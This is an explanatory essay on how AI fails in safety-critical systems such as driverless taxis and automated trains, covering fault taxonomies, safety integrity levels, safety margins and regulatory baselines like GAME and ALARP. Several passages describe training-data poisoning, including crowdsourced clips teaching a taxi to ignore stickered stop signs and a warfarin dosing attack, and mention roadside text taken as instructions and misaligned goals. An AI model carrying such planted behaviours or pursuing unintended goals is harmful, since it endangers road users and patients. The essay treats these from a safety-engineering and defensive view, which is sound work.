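# How AI Fails in Safety-Critical Systems, and What It Takes to Be Safer Than Before AI

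## Safety-critical systems and four ways AI can fail in them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, radiotherapy machines and the emergency shut-off valves of a chemical plant. Engineers have spent more than half a century learning how to keep such systems from hurting people. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work, such as steering cars, reading scans and suggesting doses. Most of this AI learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software follows instructions written by a programmer. This difference changes how a system can fail and what it takes to make it safer than the people and machines that did the job before.

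An AI system can cause harm because it is not good enough at the task (incompetence), because the machine it runs on breaks (hardware failure), because an outsider takes it over (intrusion), or because someone changes its rules by what they teach it, tell it or give it to read (indoctrination). These working definitions draw on terms that safety engineers settled on before machine learning reached their field.

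### Hazards, faults, errors and failures

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. A car rolling towards a crossing with no working brakes is in a hazardous state even if the crossing is empty. The *Glossary* of Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopaedia, follows IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, and defines risk as the probability of damage combined with its severity. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or of damage to health, property or the environment, as Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Safety is therefore a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

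Safety also differs from reliability. A car that cannot leave the depot is useless but harms nobody. For this reason, IEC 61508 separates dangerous failures, which can put the system in a dangerous state or stop it from doing its protective job, from safe failures, which cannot (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, *Typology of failure rates*). Whether a failure is dangerous depends on the surroundings, since a car that stops suddenly may be safe in a depot but not on a motorway. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) therefore begins its summary of traditional safety engineering with a description of the environment, which for an autopilot means the airplane, the weather, and the sensors, including how and how often the sensors fail.

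*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how a failure comes about, as a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

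Suppose a car's computer stores the distance to the bus ahead as an eight-digit binary number, and one memory cell wears out and sticks at 1. The stuck cell is a fault, which lies dormant as long as its digit should be 1 anyway. When the bus is 12 metres away, the computer tries to store 00001100, but the stuck cell changes it to 10001100, or 140 metres. This wrong value is an error. It may still do no harm, because a new reading may be stored in a working cell before the computer uses the wrong one, or a second sensor may override it. If the car acts on the wrong distance and doesn't brake, the error has become a failure. The failure of a component is in turn a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the sequence can begin again. A safeguard interrupts this sequence before the final failure.

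In this scheme, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function rather than its written specification, because a system can comply with a specification that describes the function badly. This distinction matters more for AI than it did in 2004. Nobody has written a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply many examples instead, and missing examples become the equivalent of gaps in a specification.

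### Random and systematic faults

A random fault is a physical fault that occurs by chance at a measurable rate. A systematic fault is a fault of design, software or training that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 applies this distinction to the resulting failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, quotes its definition of a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause. According to *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in Electropedia, the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it.

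Engineers can estimate how often random failures will happen because large numbers of similar parts fail at steady rates. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the rate may be predictable, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon that reproduces an international technical report. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the rate as constant during a component's useful life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in. If the rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A computer with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour has about one chance in 10,000 of failing during a ten-hour shift. If a car has two such computers, either of which can drive it alone, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in one shift is about one in 100 million.

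This arithmetic does not work for a systematic fault. According to the IADC Lexicon, such a fault causes a failure with a probability of 1 when its triggering conditions arise. Two computers that run the same flawed software meet those conditions at the same moment and fail together, so the second adds no protection. Avižienis and colleagues state more generally that identical duplicates protect against physical faults, but that a reproducible design fault calls for channels that different people have designed in different ways. How often a systematic fault causes harm depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, and the designers do not know what those conditions are, or they would fix the fault.

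*Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety-equipment certifier exida, says that the committee that wrote the standards' definitions decided to count random failures but not systematic ones, because it thought a change could "fix" a systematic failure permanently. The standards therefore call for calculations and spare parts to deal with random faults, and for careful development, review and testing to prevent systematic faults or to find and remove them.

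The boundary between random and systematic faults is not always clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the official definition of random hardware failure incomplete, giving the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory. Nothing has degraded in that case, yet the event is random. We count it as a random fault because its rate can be measured.

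A trained model's failures are mostly systematic. Its parameters do not wear out, and unless its designers added randomness, the same input always gives the same output. But the permanent fix the committee hoped for is hard to achieve in a trained model, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers retrain the model on more examples, which can disturb cases it used to get right. The report behind the IADC entry lists human lapses from inattention, stress and tiredness among the *random* failures, so the people AI replaces fail differently. A tired driver's mistake happens once, in one car, while a flaw in a driving model is present in every car that runs it.

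### Safety integrity levels

The current edition of IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2010), defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Each level limits how often a safety function, such as "close the valve when the pressure passes this limit", may fail dangerously. For a function that has to act once a year or less, the standard caps the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or all the time, as steering does, it caps the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

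| Level | Rarely needed: probability of failing when needed | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour | Highest hourly rate, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

To choose a level, engineers estimate the risk without the safety function and compare it with the risk they are prepared to tolerate. Say the pressure in a tank would burst it once in ten years if nothing intervened, and the owners and the regulator will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The valve has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. (Structural engineers have a cousin of this number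 in the factor of safety, the load a structure can bear divided by the load they expect.)

The figures cover only dangerous failures, and the calculation behind them counts only random hardware failures. A device must also meet separate requirements for how its makers specified, designed and checked it, which guard against systematic faults but don't measure them. A SIL 3 certificate therefore combines a calculated figure for hardware failures with a judgement about how the makers worked. When a system's main component is a trained model, most of the concern is about systematic faults, which the figure leaves out.

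The next edition begins to address AI. The draft of Part 1, presented for comment in Britain in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, groups software into technology classes that correspond to what people generally call AI. The draft covers class I software, and class II software with additional requirements from a companion document. It does not cover class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have an integrity level. The draft requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the precautions against them to other standards. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027, and the wording may change before then.

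### Four failures of a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi might work in one city, day and night, in rain but not in snow. Those limits define its operating domain, the conditions in which its makers say it can work. Its cameras and laser rangefinders send data to an onboard computer, where a trained model recognises what is around the car and chooses a path. A radio link connects the car to a control room, which sends map updates and, every month or so, a new version of the model.

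One evening, a self-driving taxi fails to stop for a man crossing the road with a large mirror, because its training examples contained nothing like a pair of legs under a reflection of the sky. The cameras and computer work correctly, and nobody has tampered with the model. This failure is incompetence, which means the system could not do the task at all. Any other taxi in the fleet would also have driven on, and so would this one the next evening. Incompetence is relative to a situation, so a taxi that drives better than most people can still be incompetent when someone carries a mirror across the road.

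The stuck memory cell that turned 12 metres into 140 is a hardware failure, meaning that the machine did not work as specified. The model would have braked for the bus if the computer had given it the right distance. Hardware failures also include faults in sensors and the power supply, such as water behind a camera lens, no matter how good the software that processes the camera's images is.

Suppose a stranger obtains a maintenance engineer's password, connects over the radio link and disables the brakes. This failure is an intrusion, meaning that someone gained access they should not have had. The model's skill doesn't matter here, because the intruder can bypass the model.

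For indoctrination, suppose the operator improves the model with clips of good driving that the public sends in. Someone sends several thousand clips in which drivers roll through any stop sign with a small yellow sticker, and the next version of the model does the same. *Did something it learned or read change its rules?* Yes, and the other three tests reveal no failure, because the taxi can stop at a sign, the computer is sound, and the sender used a form open to everyone.

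Investigators could often separate the four by replaying the taxi's recorded inputs. If the original model makes the same mistake on a working computer, that points to incompetence. If the original model gets it right and the version from the car gets it wrong, somebody or something altered the model, and the access logs and training data should show which. If both get it right on a working computer, investigators would suspect the car's own computer or commands from outside the model. Replay can't identify failures whose cause is in the recording, such as bad images from a faulty camera or roadside text that the model treats as an instruction. The original model will repeat those mistakes, so they will look like incompetence.

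Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. An attacker who breaks into the operator's servers to plant training clips commits both an intrusion and an indoctrination, and the operator has two vulnerabilities to fix. A paint pattern that makes a model misread a sign involves no break-in and leaves the rules unchanged, so it counts as incompetence under these tests, even though there is an attacker and a security team could reasonably treat it as a security problem. Misalignment, where a capable system pursues goals that its makers did not intend and no attacker planted, can pass all four tests and still do harm.

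### Earlier classifications of AI failure

The nearest precedent for the list is again the work of Avižienis and colleagues. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, in hardware or in software, and with or without malice. Eight two-way choices allow 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely. Their scheme includes physical faults, "incompetence faults" and intrusion attempts. By incompetence they mean harmful mistakes by developers or operators who lack the professional skill for the job, whereas the list here applies the word to the machine itself. They have no separate class for indoctrination, which is understandable because few critical systems learned anything at the time.

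Later schemes for classifying AI failures mostly leave out hardware. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts failures by their consequences, how intentional they were, how preventable they were, and the stage of the product's life at which they were introduced. It excludes hardware as out of scope and "increasingly irrelevant" as software becomes more portable. That may be fair for a chatbot, but it is a strange assumption to make about a driverless taxi, whose software is useless without a particular set of cameras and brakes.

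Other schemes sort failures by technical cause or by remedy. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) records a system's purpose, how its makers built it, and the technical cause of the harm, such as "concept drift", where real conditions no longer match the training data. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which covers groups of cooperating AI agents, sorts failures by where the repair must happen: in the software around the agents, in one agent's role, or in what the agents know about the task. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) shows why identifying the symptom is not enough. A model's wrong answer may come from a missing check for invented legal citations, an out-of-date document index, or a supplier's silent update. These causes look the same to the user, but each needs a different repair.

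The best-known division, from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), sorts failures by whether there was an adversary. Failures are intentional when someone actively tries to subvert the system, and unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The paper lists eleven intentional and six unintentional failures, and reports that Microsoft changed its software development process to use the scheme. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also draws on it. For a safety engineer, the scheme has a gap, because a result caused by a stuck memory cell is unintentional but not formally correct.

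That division reflects an older disagreement about whether safety includes protection against attackers. Gao and colleagues describe both sides. Some researchers want to keep safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, formally separate from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argued in 2016 that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people is not functionally safe. For a taxi, the second view seems right, because a crash harms the passenger just as much when an attacker causes it.

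Kumar and colleagues list eleven attacks and note whether each one violates access or authorisation in the traditional technical sense. Four do, including tampering with a model while a customer downloads it. Poisoning the training data is among the seven that don't. In their example, researchers contaminated 8% of the training data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. This kind of attack requires no special privileges, so stricter access controls would not have kept the bad data out.

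## What a safety margin is, and what "safer than before AI" means

Engineers need to know how close a system is to failing, as well as how it can fail. For beams and cables, they express this closeness as a number. If a beam breaks under a load of 30 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of three small cars, and has to carry 20 kN, its factor of safety is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. Its margin of safety is the factor minus one, or 0.5, so the load could grow by half before the beam broke. A beam with a margin of zero can only just carry its load, and one with a negative margin breaks in ordinary use.

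The safety factor allows for what designers don't know, such as flaws in the steel or the size of the crowd on a balcony. Building designers commonly aim for a factor of about 2, and pressure vessel designers for 3.5 to 4. Aircraft designers often settle for 1.5, because a plane with a factor of 5 would probably be too heavy to take off, and they make up for the lower factor with strict quality control and maintenance. By that logic, a trained model needs a generous factor, since its makers know less about its limits than bridge builders know about steel.

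### Load and strength in an AI system

Each of the four failures has something that plays the part of load and something that plays the part of strength.

| Failure | Load | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | How difficult the situation is | The most difficult situation the system can handle |
| Hardware failure | Heat, wear, and the number of parts that fail together | The stress and the number of lost parts the machine can survive |
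| Intrusion | The skill, time and money an attacker will spend | The skill, time and money a break-in requires |
| Indoctrination | The amount of misleading material that reaches the system | The amount needed to change the system's rules |

Hardware failure is the most similar to the beam. A taxi with three computers, any one of which can drive it, can lose two and keep driving. If its engineers expect to lose at most one between services, the factor is 2 and the margin is 1. For intrusion, we can roughly measure both capacity and load in money. If breaking into the taxi costs €100,000 × 5 = €500,000 and the likely attackers would spend up to €100,000, the factor is 5. If someone then publishes a tool that does the job for €50,000, the factor falls overnight to 0.5, even though the taxi hasn't changed.

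The analogy works poorly for incompetence, because difficulty has no unit. A beam that holds 30 kN also holds 25 kN, but a model that handles heavy rain at night may still fail to stop for a man with a mirror on a clear evening. A situation that is hard for the model may be easy for any human driver, so nobody can rank situations from easy to hard and mark the point where the model starts to fail.

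Attackers cause a different problem. An intruder or someone who plants training clips tries many approaches and picks the easiest, so the load depends on where the strength is lowest, unlike the load gravity puts on a building. The strength also changes every time the operator installs a new version of the model. A single factor of safety for a whole AI system would therefore mean very little. Four separate estimates are more useful, even if the one for incompetence is only a list of tested conditions.

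### Less harm on average, or more room before failure

"Safer than before AI" can mean that the new system does less harm on average than the old one, or that it operates further from the point at which it fails. A system can achieve either without the other.

Suppose the trains on a city line run at 72 km/h and need 200 metres to stop. Under the old signals they keep 600 metres apart, three times the stopping distance, and about once in ten years a driver misses a red light and hits the train in front. The operator then automates the line. Because the computers never miss a signal, the operator lets the trains run 250 metres apart to fit in more of them. It expects one collision in twenty years, almost certainly on an autumn morning when wet leaves halve the braking power. If the collisions are equally bad, average harm has halved, but the factor of safety has fallen from 3 to 1.25.

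On such a morning a train needs 400 metres to stop. The old spacing would have left 200 metres to spare, but at the new spacing the train hits a stationary train ahead at about 44 km/h. The operator included those mornings when it estimated that the automated line would have fewer collisions on average than the old one, but its forecast of how often they occur may be wrong. If leaves are a problem four times as often as forecast, the automated line will have a collision about every five years. The old line would still have had one every ten years, because its crashes came from inattention.

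*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group for the European Commission, describes platooning, in which electronically linked lorries follow one another at a short gap. In simulator studies, professional drivers took over well when the system asked them in good time and nothing was going wrong. In another simulator study, drivers had two seconds to react to a sudden failure just before a curve, and none of them kept the car on the road. A shorter gap between lorries leaves the driver less time to take over when something fails.

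Average harm matters more than the margin, because a margin is worth having only for the harm it prevents. But a system's future average harm can only be estimated, and the margin limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. An operator who claims to be safer than before should be able to show that average harm is lower and that the margin is no smaller, or explain what has replaced the lost margin.

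### The argument for the pre-AI baseline

Comparing a new system with the people and machines it replaces seems natural. The argument behind it, spelled out, goes roughly like this:

1. People accepted the risk of the old system.
2. A replacement that is no riskier than what people accepted wrongs nobody.
3. The old risk and the new risk are comparable.
4. Therefore, a system with AI is acceptable if it is no riskier than the system it replaces.

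People probably did not accept the old risk, at least on the roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, as saying in 2016, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." He was arguing for driverless cars, but he also found the existing toll unacceptable, and pointed to 35,200 road deaths in the previous year. A child who walks to school beside a busy road has not agreed to the risk, and most hospital patients don't know how often staff give the wrong dose. People put up with such risks because they had no better way to travel or get treatment. Once a better way exists, the fact that they put up with the old level of risk is a poor reason to keep it.

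In its guide to automated road transport, *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), France's national technical agency for ski lifts and guided transport (STRMTG) refuses to accept a system with an unsatisfactory safety record as a reference for judging a new one. Showing that a new system is as safe as a bad one is therefore not enough to get permission to run it. The old level of risk is better understood as an upper limit on the new system's risk, and meeting that limit is only a weak reason to stop improving.

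An equally risky replacement can still wrong someone, depending on who bears the risk. Suppose traffic in a city kills 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars change those figures to 30 and 50. Total deaths fall from 100 to 80, but ten more pedestrians die. Most people both walk and ride, and many of them are safer overall, but someone who never gets into a car is now less safe for the benefit of those who do.

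Bonnefon and colleagues would reject these cars. They require that no category of road user be at greater risk than under a benchmark based on conventional driving, and they apply the test to every new model or update so that a developer can't use a good average to conceal a bad version. They would even let regulators make cars behave differently around cyclists and pedestrians to correct the unequal protection these groups had in the old traffic, since on their view it would be unfair to reproduce the old distribution of risk.

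BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a German commission's report to the federal transport ministry, reaches a similar limit by different reasoning. The commission allows that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justified if it lowers every road user's risk equally. Everyone then has reason to agree to it before anyone knows who will be hurt, much as with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can name beforehand. The pedestrians in the example have no such reason, because they can see in advance that their risk will rise. The commission also holds that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

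An AI's safety can't be compared with past practice when nobody did the task before. Suppose an AI monitors the heartbeats of 100,000 people at home every night and calls ambulances. This service would be safer than no monitoring if it saved more people than it harmed, but it would probably be less safe than a nurse at every bedside. Whether it passes therefore depends on the baseline, and there is no past practice on which to base that choice.

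French law allows a separate safety study when no comparable system exists. Another solution is a fixed limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such limits can be set without a comparable earlier system, but somebody has to choose the number, and with AI somebody also has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates for the most advanced general-purpose systems so unreliable that thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

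Even when a predecessor exists, it has to be compared with the AI system under the same conditions. Bonnefon and colleagues note that drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare anyway, and that new cars often have other safety equipment that older ones lack. A partially automated car should therefore be compared with a conventional car that has the same equipment, on the same road.

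### Rules that regulators use

France has made this baseline law. A 2017 decree requires every new metro, tram or other guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable ones, for passengers, staff and third parties. This principle is called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), or GAMAB among railway engineers. The transport code requires the same of automated road transport. In both cases, designers must take into account experience with earlier systems and advances in engineering practice, so the required level of safety rises over time.

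The word "overall" allows an operator to make up for a weak component with a stronger one elsewhere or with stricter maintenance. But STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide for urban rail, sets two limits on these trade-offs. Designers may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. They also may not count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the new trains, because the agency believes this would inevitably make future systems less safe.

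The agency has chosen to protect the safety standard of each system, so it doesn't count the benefit to travellers who switch from driving to the tram. This may lead to more deaths overall, since a slightly less safe tram could still save many lives if it took enough cars off the road. But driving is so much more dangerous than taking a tram that counting those travellers could justify almost any tram.

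Comparison is also only one of three ways to satisfy the French rule for automated road transport. Designers must first follow any regulations or recognised technical standards that apply. Where there are none, they can either compare the system with an existing one that has run for at least two years with good results, or analyse each hazard in detail. STRMTG normally expects the existing system to be of the same type. Designers who use comparison for an automated bus service would therefore normally have to show that it is as safe as an earlier automated service, not that it is safer than buses with human drivers.

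The German commission considers licensing automated driving unjustifiable unless the technology promises less harm than human driving, a condition it calls "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the cars off the road. Unlike the French rule, this condition requires an improvement, but the commission does not specify how large. It separately requires that attacks and weaknesses in the system not cause such harm that people permanently lose confidence in road transport. STRMTG also leaves cybersecurity to a separate analysis, so a good result against the baseline for ordinary driving is little evidence of the margin against intrusion.

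The main alternative to these rules requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), without comparing it to a baseline. Koessler and colleagues trace the approach to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Many industries combine it with two fixed limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing risk until further measures would cost too much for what they achieve.

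Versions of the rule differ on how much cost is too much. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes one used with railway risk matrices, in which the cost of a measure should usually not outweigh its safety benefit. Under the stricter version quoted by Koessler and colleagues, an operator can leave a measure out only when its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a second brake circuit for a fleet of taxis costs €3 million and prevents harm that the regulator values at €2 million. The operator can leave it out under the milder version but probably has to fit it under the stricter one.

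Koessler and colleagues report that critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. van Veen sees a weakness in the matrices, because the people who draw them choose the values along their edges. Still, ALARP corrects the main fault of the baseline. If a €10 sensor would prevent half of a taxi's remaining crashes, an operator who already matches human drivers may leave it out under the baseline alone, but not under ALARP. However, a system can satisfy ALARP and still be more dangerous than its predecessor if improvements are expensive and the risk stays under the upper limit. It seems sensible to apply both, with the baseline as the maximum allowed risk and ALARP as the reason to reduce it further. European railway engineers already have both methods available. According to Global Railway Review, when they cannot compare a system with a reference system,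 they can make an explicit estimate of its risk and judge that by ALARP.

### Reasons to do better than the baseline

An operator who aims only to match the old system's safety will often make things worse. For example, a developer may estimate that its car causes 10% fewer injuries than human drivers do, with an error of 30 percentage points either way, so the car could actually cause 20% more. The next update may also perform differently from the version the developer measured.

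The safety margin also needs to be larger when effects differ between groups. In the city with 100 road deaths, a 20% overall improvement was not enough to protect pedestrians. Unless the gains are spread evenly, only a larger overall improvement is likely to leave every group at least as safe as before. A flaw shared by a whole fleet can also injure many people at once.

Public reaction matters too, although it is harder to defend as a reason, because media coverage doesn't make a death worse. The French agency examines collective accidents separately partly because of their severity and partly because of their impact in the media, which it links to people's aversion to such events. Even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths has reason to avoid spectacular accidents, because if a society abandons a useful technology after one, it loses the lives that technology would have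 saved.

### The cost of waiting

A large safety margin takes time to achieve, and people die in the meantime. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled two policies for driverless cars. One allows the cars to be sold when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. The study found no conditions under which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths, and in some cases it led to over half a million more. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy could prevent thousands of American deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

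A simplified calculation shows why waiting leads to more deaths. Suppose driverless cars do a quarter of the driving behind the 35,200 annual deaths Rosekind mentioned. Cars that are 10% safer would save 880 people a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 7,920. If the better cars will arrive on the same date under either policy, early release saves 880 more people each year until then and just as many afterward. If experience on the road helps developers improve the cars faster, waiting also delays the better cars.

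Waiting would save more lives only if early release delayed the better cars or put people off using them, which could happen. If a scandal kept all driverless cars off the road for one year just when the 90% version was ready, the loss would be 7,920 lives, as many as nine years of early release had saved. An argument for waiting on these grounds needs an estimate of how likely such a scandal is, and how much less likely a more cautious release would make it.

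The RAND comparison is about average harm. It assumes the cars are 10% safer, which is hard to establish in practice, and it does not measure how close they come to failure. Its case for deploying early is also strongest where the old system kills many people, so it applies better to roads than to a railway control room. If a task killed ten people a year before AI, a system that is 10% safer and does a quarter of the work saves one person every four years. Ten more years of testing would then mean two or three more deaths, while a single bad accident could kill far more people.

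### When added safety leads to more danger

People who feel better protected sometimes take greater risks, a response known as risk compensation. Something similar can happen across a whole transport system. If driverless taxis are 10% safer per kilometre but so cheap that people travel 20% further, deaths rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). To keep the total from rising, the risk per kilometre must fall by about 17%. Some would call the extra travel a fair exchange for passengers, but it doesn't benefit the pedestrians they pass. Bonnefon and colleagues don't accept other benefits, such as less congestion, as compensation for an increase in physical harm.

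Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take this worry much further and argue that safety measures for AI may do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. They reason the same way about AI. A serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse they expect things to be. Safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. So, if people should not do what they expect to make things worse, they should not add the safety measures.

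Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect control keeps getting harder to achieve, while destruction takes no precision. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

Others accept that the climber will fall and propose a net. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary precautions of this kind, but they doubt that a net could catch a sufficiently powerful AI, and they note that nobody can undo a death. They concede that some measures, such as handles fixed to the cliff, both prevent falls and soften them. Climbing with handles may be a good idea even though it takes the climber higher.

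A third group objects to judging everything by the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that in the case of AI nobody can be so sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early, smaller disaster might prevent a later one.

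This last objection weakens their argument more than they admit. The argument needs a close link between a late first failure and a worse future overall, and most safety-critical systems have no such link. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or to maintenance checklists for aircraft. They accept that checklists may have encouraged larger planes and therefore deadlier crashes, but say the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. The same reasoning applies to better brakes on a driverless taxi, because the operator decides whether to enlarge the fleet and a regulator can refuse permission.

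Unlike the climber, who cannot have the chalk without the height, an operator can install better brakes without running more taxis. The argument still partly holds where people add safety measures in order to put more at risk, as with the trains that run closer together. The remedy in those cases is to keep the safety measure and limit the exposure directly, by setting a minimum distance between trains or a maximum number of cars on one version of a model.

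### Comparing the whole system with and without AI

Many AI systems assist people rather than replace them, for example by advising a doctor or checking a chemist's plans. The relevant baseline for these systems is the same people working without the AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for this baseline in response to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The LabSafety Bench paper concluded that current models are unsafe to use because none passed 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a hazard gets through only if both the researcher and the AI miss it.

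An AI assistant that would be dangerous on its own can make the people who use it much safer. In one of Radpour's examples, a researcher notices 80 of every 100 hazards and the AI notices 70. If their mistakes are independent, the AI catches 14 of the 20 hazards that the researcher misses, and 6 get through. The AI helps even more when a tired researcher on a night shift notices only half the hazards, because the number that get through falls from 50 to 15. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

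The benefit depends on the AI and the researcher making independent mistakes. If the AI tends to overlook the same hazards as the researcher and catches only 5 of the 20 the researcher misses, 15 still get through. The researcher may also pay less attention because the AI is checking too, and Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is one in which people defer uncritically to a wrong answer. If the AI catches 70% of the hazards, the pair is still safer than the researcher was alone as long as the researcher notices more than a third of all hazards. If the researcher stops looking altogether, 30 get through, ten more than before the AI was introduced.

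People who have dismissed fifty false alarms are likely to dismiss the next true one too, so false alarms can lead to missed hazards. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance and missed hazards as the real danger, which is reasonable for a single alarm but not for a long series of them. A fair trial would therefore measure what people do with the AI over months of routine work. Multiplying two accuracy scores gives only a first guess.

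The same approach works for an AI that does replace someone. A driverless taxi service has cars, mechanics, a control room and a radio link, while the old service had cars, mechanics and drivers. Comparing only their driving records would miss the new risk that a stranger might disable the brakes through the radio link. The French rules also require operators to show that the whole system is safe when they change a single component.

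However, "without AI" could mean spending the money on something else instead of leaving things as they were. In Radpour's example, adding a second, equally careful researcher would reduce the missed hazards from 20 to 4, while adding the AI would reduce them to 6. A laboratory that could afford either would be safer with the second researcher, provided that the two researchers don't get tired at the same time.

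## Incompetence: when the system is not good enough for the task

A system can have the ability a task requires and still fail under particular conditions. *A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) illustrates this with an American court case from 1966. A motel guest who could normally avoid doors walked into a closed glass one at night. He didn't see it because the room behind it was lit and he was looking at a colleague inside. Karlapalem distinguishes a system's capability, which is what its makers expect it to deliver, from its competency, which is what it does successfully. An operator needs to know the conditions in which a system stops being competent, and a demonstration in good conditions doesn't reveal them.

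### Unfamiliar and rare cases

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its answers match a set of examples as closely as possible. It does not determine how the model behaves on inputs far from those examples, but the model still produces an output for any input. Engineers call a difference between the training examples and the cases met in use distribution shift. A model that learned from one hospital's scans may do worse at another hospital with a different scanner. The shift can also be gradual, as when new kinds of electric scooter appear on the streets.

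Rare events cause trouble even when driving conditions stay the same as in training. Suppose a city produces 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a man with a mirror or a sofa in the road, and each kind occurs once in 100 million kilometres of driving. Together they occur once every 10,000 kilometres. If a developer trains a self-driving taxi on 50 million kilometres of driving, about 61% of the kinds (e^(−0.5)) never appear in the data. The taxi then meets a kind of event that was missing from its training about every 16,500 kilometres. Doubling the data raises this only to about 27,000 kilometres. The taxi will handle many of these events anyway, since it can avoid a sofa as it would any other obstacle, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

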